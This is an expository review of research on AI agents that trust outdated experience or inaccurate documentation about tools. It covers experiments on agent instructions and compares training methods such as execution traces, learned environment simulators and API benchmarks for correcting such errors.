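Each agent completed a task on one version and then a similar task on either the same version or the other one. A control group did only the second task. Agents could search the current documentation at any time, or read the stored record to see what their request had done.

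Most agents with outdated experience did neither. The team then tried adding various instructions to the final task. The two most useful had the following effects on the success rate of agents with outdated experience:

| Instruction in the final task | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
| Read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

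Reading the documentation solved the problem only when the documentation contained the answer. Reading back the result worked in both cases, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model. The documentation in this experiment was never false. If it had been, telling agents to read it first could have led them into the error, while reading back the result might still have revealed the error.

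The position of the instruction mattered a great deal. Success fell to 29% when it was in the system prompt, the general instructions that an agent receives before any task. Agents then searched the documentation for their first task but hardly ever for the second. Announcing that the service had changed and giving version numbers in the tool descriptions raised success only to 50%.

The service can also do part of the checking. When it automatically returned the stored record after every change, success rose from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the mistake but made no further change. In the experiment with planted solutions, the agent also didn't respond to information it could see.

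Repeated success made agents less careful. Their success rate on the changed service was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Saving experience in notes instead of the conversation reduced the harm but didn't remove it, partly because most of the notes recorded the outdated field or value. The services were small and artificial, and each changed in only one way, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But the results of earlier probes are also saved experience, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that LTP's stored responses need updating when a tool's behaviour changes.

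Suppose an agent has recorded that export stops at 100 rows and now exports customers one month at a time. If the maintainers raise the cap to 1,000, the agent will make more calls than it needs, but it will still get every customer. If they lower the cap to 50, it will silently lose customers from every month that has more than 50. The agent could catch the loss by comparing the number of customers it copied with the 640 in the table, even if it had no record of the cap.

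## Can training on recorded behaviour correct the error?

When an agent calls export(1000) on a table of 640 customers and gets 100 rows, the log of that call is text that a developer can add to a training set. The log records what the server returned, whereas a tutorial may repeat the manual's figure of 1,000.

A log, like a probe, shows the cap only if the call reaches it. Ordinary training text includes some recorded behaviour, such as the output saved in notebooks, but since 2025 several teams have deliberately produced large numbers of recordings.

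### Execution traces

Most code models train on source code as plain text. Meta's FAIR CodeGen team argues in *CWM* (2025) that this teaches a model what code looks like but not enough about what it does. The team trained its own 32-billion-parameter model, Code World Model, partly on execution traces of Python programs.

Each trace begins with the source code, then alternates between the values of the local variables and the line that runs next. An ellipsis stands for any value that hasn't changed since the last step. If export ran in Python, part of its trace would contain the following:

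1. State: limit is 1000.
2. Line: n = min(limit, MAX_ROWS)
3. State: limit is unchanged and n is 100.
4. Line: return table[:n]
5. Return value: a list of 100 rows.

The format leaves out global variables, so the trace wouldn't give the value of MAX_ROWS. It would still show that a limit of 1,000 became 100, even without the settings file.

The team traced more than 120 million Python functions from online sources. It generated inputs for them by fuzzing and prompting a Llama 3 model, so the traces can include unusual inputs that a tutorial would leave out. It also traced correct and incorrect solutions to programming contests, and the unit tests of more than 21,000 project builds. Qwen3 32B then rewrote many of the traces in plain English. The team discarded any rewrite whose final result differed from the trace's, which left 75 million rewrites.

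To run so many projects, the team first used an agent that read each project's documentation. The team notes that such documentation can be inaccurate because nothing verifies it and maintainers have little incentive to update it. The team therefore also used the projects' automated build instructions, which must be correct for the build to succeed.

A second dataset records 3 million attempts by agents to fix bugs. The team kept the failed attempts so that the model would learn how the environment responds whether or not the agent succeeds.

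Code World Model scores 94.3% on CruxEval, a test of predicting the output of short Python functions. This score doesn't show how much the traces contributed, since the model also trained on the agents' attempts and went through reinforcement learning. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters, from scratch on traces that imitate the use of a debugger. It predicted 57.7% of the CruxEval outputs correctly, so this kind of training can apparently teach even a small model a good deal about execution. But CruxEval isn't designed to test functions whose behaviour contradicts their manuals, so a high score is little evidence that a model would get those right.

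### Errors that remain

A model can learn from accurate recordings and still predict the wrong result. Rahmani (*Debugging Code World Models*, 2026) had Code World Model write out traces for short programs. The model got the right output for 85.0% of 800 CruxEval questions and 91.4% of 723 questions based on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. Most of the errors were wrong predictions, though a few traces were too long for the token limit. Text strings made up 46% of the outputs in CruxEval but 73% of the wrong ones.

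In a further test, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. The model made no mistakes in 70 programs that nested five levels of functions on numbers, lists and other non-string data. With string functions, its accuracy was 75% at two levels and 25% at five. The model had applied these string functions correctly 95.3% of the time individually, so if its errors were independent, its accuracy at five levels would have been about 79%.

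Rahmani attributes this to tokenization, which can group the same characters into different tokens in different places. The separator "-." is one token by itself, but that token doesn't appear in the string "a-.-.b", so the model can fail to find the separator there.

Long programs caused a different error. Rahmani gave the model programs of up to 128 lines, in which each line rearranged the values of five variables. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, mainly because it wrote the next line of the program incorrectly and then followed its own mistake. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model was still 90% accurate at 128 lines.

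None of these errors comes from trusting documentation. They suggest that the model would handle export's cap, which is a comparison of two whole numbers, better than it would reproduce 100 rows of names and addresses.

### Traces from thousands of libraries

Programmers read manuals mostly for libraries and services, so traces that include library calls are more relevant to documentation bias. Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, produced such traces from 4 million source files in 14 languages:

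1. A language model rewrites each file so that it reports its state at 15 to 25 points and gives the same result every time.
2. A language model writes three to five tests for it.
3. The program runs three times in an isolated container.
4. The team discards the file if the reports are empty or differ between runs.

This left 1.3 million pairs of code and traces, covering 5,430 libraries. Gupta and colleagues say they discarded about 75%, though keeping 1.3 million out of 4 million would mean discarding about two thirds.

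Running each program three times is a sensible check, since a model can't learn to predict a random number. But it also excludes real behaviour that varies, such as a service returning fewer rows when it is busy. A fixed cap of 100 rows would pass the check, but it couldn't be recorded in a container without access to the customer database.

The traces record what a library installed in the container actually does. If a test had called SciPy's i0 function with an input of 713 while the bug existed, the trace would show infinity. But a model wrote the tests, and it would be unlikely to choose one of the few inputs that overflow. The files also come from Stack-Edu, a collection of code selected for its teaching value, and the team traced only those with a quality score of at least 7 out of 10.

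Traces are a small part of CodeAlchemy. They total 7.4 billion tokens, compared with about 112 billion in a dataset of mediocre code that a model rewrote. The model added documentation, tests and stand-ins for missing dependencies. A stand-in for export would return whatever the model predicted export returns, quite possibly 1,000 rows.

The traces are hard to predict. On 1,050 held-out programs chosen for their difficulty, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reproduced 5.6% of the traces exactly and scored 30.8% on a looser measure of overlap. On that measure, a 3-billion-parameter model that Gupta and colleagues trained on their data scored 15.4%, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 9.5%. Familiarity with the trace format may explain some of the smaller model's lead over Gemma.

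### From programs to whole environments

An agent usually sees terminal output and tool responses, not the variables inside a program. A language world model predicts how such an environment will respond to an action. Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two of them on more than 10 million records of interactions with terminals, MCP tools, search engines, software projects and graphical interfaces. Each model makes a prediction of the form

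predicted output = f(c, earlier outputs, actions so far)

where c describes the environment. For export, c would include the tool's description, and the latest action would be export(1000). Training pushes the prediction towards the recorded output of 100 rows, even if the description gives the limit as 1,000.

The models first learned to predict recorded outputs directly. They then trained on about 7,000 examples that included reasoning before the prediction. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that a judging model scored highly and that, in some cases, also passed an automatic check.

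To measure fidelity, the team collected 2,170 real responses from runs by strong agents. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real response and rated the prediction's format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The model's score is the average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

The judge requires the result of a calculation to match exactly, but content that existed before the agent started only has to be plausible, since no model could predict, for example, which compiler version a machine has. This is fair to the model but makes divergences harder to measure. Both the customer table and the cap existed before the call, so the judge might accept a prediction of 640 rows as plausible. But the judge also has the real response, which had 100 rows, and might lower the rating because of the mismatch.

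The table gives the scores for three of the seven kinds of environment and the average for all seven:

| Model | Tool calls | Terminal | Software projects | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B, before training | 57.9 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, after training | 64.8 | 54.0 | 65.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, before training | 68.3 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, after training | 68.2 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
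| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |

The larger model didn't improve on tool calls, the category closest to export. Facts were also the hardest part to learn. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model's rating for factual accuracy rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5 but remained the lowest of its five ratings.

Some of the improvement probably had little to do with particular tools. In one experiment, a model was trained with the reinforcement learning on terminal records alone, and its score for tool calls still rose by 5.0 points. Those records didn't include the tools, so the model can't have learned from them what the tools return. It seems to have become better at predicting responses in general, which is useful but wouldn't reveal an undocumented cap.

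In one task, Postfix, a mail server program, was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Postfix checks the recipient first and then chooses a delivery route. Before the training, the model predicted the reverse order, so it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted the order correctly and added the list's addresses to the table of valid recipients. On tasks from the same benchmark, the share of the model's explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. The model's original mistake about Postfix was a mistake about how software behaves, but nothing indicates that it came from documentation.

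Zuo and colleagues also used the larger model to simulate tools for training other agents, which doesn't require knowing what any real tool does. They instructed it to produce errors, split results across pages and withhold parts of an answer. Training with this simulator raised the agent's success rate on MCPMark, a benchmark of multi-step tool tasks, from 21.5% to 33.8%. Without those instructions, the rate rose to 24.6%. The instructions also described the environment in more detail, so the withheld results may not explain the whole difference. Still, an agent that has practised with incomplete results may be more likely to check whether 100 rows are the whole table, whatever limit the manual gives.

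### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

A developer might hope to get the same predictions by showing a strong model a few recorded examples in its prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, compared this with fine-tuning in five text environments. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. The prompted models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had three examples each:

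| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (API responses) | 0% | 48.9% |

In the first two environments, fixed rules determine most responses, and the small fine-tuned model learned them almost perfectly. The zero for API responses is partly due to strict scoring, in which one different word makes a long response wrong. But the gap was also large on a measure of shared words, where no prompted model scored above 14% and the fine-tuned model scored 79%.

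API responses also contain stored data, such as prices and names, which three examples can't supply. Li and colleagues don't separate knowledge of an API's data from knowledge of its rules, so the result doesn't show that the model learned a rule such as a row cap.

### Filters that bring the documentation back

Recordings can correct documentation only if the ones that contradict it stay in the training data. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a simulator of more than 7,000 real web APIs so that researchers could test agents without relying on live services. They argue that documentation alone can't capture how a complex system works, so they generated 200 requests for each available API, sent them to the live servers and recorded the responses. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to produce each response from the documentation and the request.

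Before training, however, they had GPT-4o remove responses that didn't match the documentation. They explain that much of the documentation was poor, and that responses that departed from it could harm the model's performance. They also removed most failed calls, some of which had failed because the API no longer worked as documented. To enlarge the dataset, they had GPT-4o invent more requests and responses, and again discarded any that didn't match the documentation.

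This was a reasonable choice for a simulator that has to handle unfamiliar APIs, for which the documentation is its only guide. If many training examples contradicted their documentation, the model might learn to disregard it. But the filter removes the records that could teach a model where documentation is wrong. The test questions came from the same filtered collection, so the simulator's scores can't show the effect of removing those records.

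The filter may also miss cases where the software departs from its documentation without raising an error, such as when export(1000) returns only 100 rows. Meta's team did the opposite with its traces, discarding any plain-English account that disagreed with the recording.

One result suggests that following the documentation and imitating the API are different skills. On successful calls to unfamiliar APIs, GPT-4o rated OpenAI's o1-preview 7.67 out of 10 for following the documentation and the request, and the simulator 6.86. But the simulator's responses were closer to the real ones, scoring 35.6 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, compared with 19.2 for o1-preview. The simulator may have learned only the usual layout of these responses, so Guo and colleagues haven't shown that it learned undocumented behaviour.

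Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, used language models instead of recordings of real software. The models designed 1,062 imaginary APIs and simulated their responses while an agent worked on tasks. A program rejects any response that doesn't fit the documented schema, and the simulator tries again. The simulator's instructions also require the number of items in a list to follow the page settings in the request. In this simulation, export(1000) on a table of 640 customers would return all 640.

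An imaginary API has no implementation, so its specification is the only standard of correctness, and a response with missing fields is a mistake by the simulator. Agents fine-tuned on 13,500 of these simulated runs improved by up to 50.0% on AppWorld and 36.7% on OfficeBench, two benchmarks with unfamiliar apps. But the agents never practised with a tool that contradicts its documentation, so they may have learned to treat every successful response as complete. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

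### What helps a model use a new function?

Recorded behaviour is only one kind of information that a developer could give a model about an unfamiliar function. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, compared several others, using 1,670 tasks that involve 856 new or changed functions from 20 Python libraries. They selected tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had failed three times without help, then added different information to its prompt:

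| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Name | 20.4% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Explanation of the mechanism | 3.2% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Name, parameters and examples | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

The explanation did badly partly because it seldom led the model to the right function. With the explanation alone, the model called that function in only 14.0% of its answers. When the model already had the function's name and parameters, adding the explanation raised its score from 43.0% to 46.9%.

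Examples also beat the name and parameters for the five other models in the study. Some of this advantage arose because Liu and colleagues had used the same examples to write the benchmark's tasks. When they substituted new examples, the score on the affected tasks fell from 67.8% to 61.0%. For functions whose parameters had changed, the score was 8 points lower with the new examples than with the name and parameters.

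A language model wrote the examples from the documentation, so this result is not clear support for training on recorded behaviour, even though an example shows a function in use. About 88% of the examples ran successfully. A successful run rules out a wrong function name but not a wrong idea of the call's result. For instance, the line rows = export(1000) would run without an error.

The benchmark also tests whether a model calls a function correctly, not whether it knows what the function returns. Source code might be more useful for a question about how many rows `export` returns.

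Fine-tuning was a poor substitute for information in the prompt. On functions that weren't in the training data, it raised the score from 0.3% to at most 2.3% when the prompt lacked that information, and from 71.3% to as much as 85.3% when the prompt included all of it. The model had mostly learned how to use information about a function. Since the information in training was largely correct, the model might also have become more likely to follow a manual that is wrong.

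Without information in the prompt, the model scored 17.6 points higher when trained on the functions in the test than when trained on other functions. Specific facts can therefore enter the weights, but the score was still far below what the model achieved with the facts in the prompt.

### Known divergences and new releases

None of these projects appears to have measured errors in cases where the documentation is known to be wrong about what the software does. Their data may include many such cases, but nobody labelled them, so a better average score doesn't show that a model makes fewer errors in them.

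An experiment could train one model on several tutorials and the manual for export, and a second model on the same text plus logs of calls that hit the cap. Both models would then answer questions about calls that aren't in the logs, such as export(500) on a table of 5,000 rows. Correctly documented functions would again serve as a comparison.

A successful correction might not last, because software changes. Of the 856 functions in NovelAPIBench, 168 were existing functions whose parameters had changed, in most cases since late 2023. If the next version of export raises the cap to the 1,000 stated in the manual, a model that learned 100 from the logs will be wrong. Recordings from different versions can also contradict each other. Meta's team traced earlier versions of some projects, so its data may contain two different results for the same call.

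Logs are easier to keep current outside the model's weights. When a new version of the software comes out, a developer can delete the old log or an agent can repeat the call, but changing what the model has stored in its weights takes further training.
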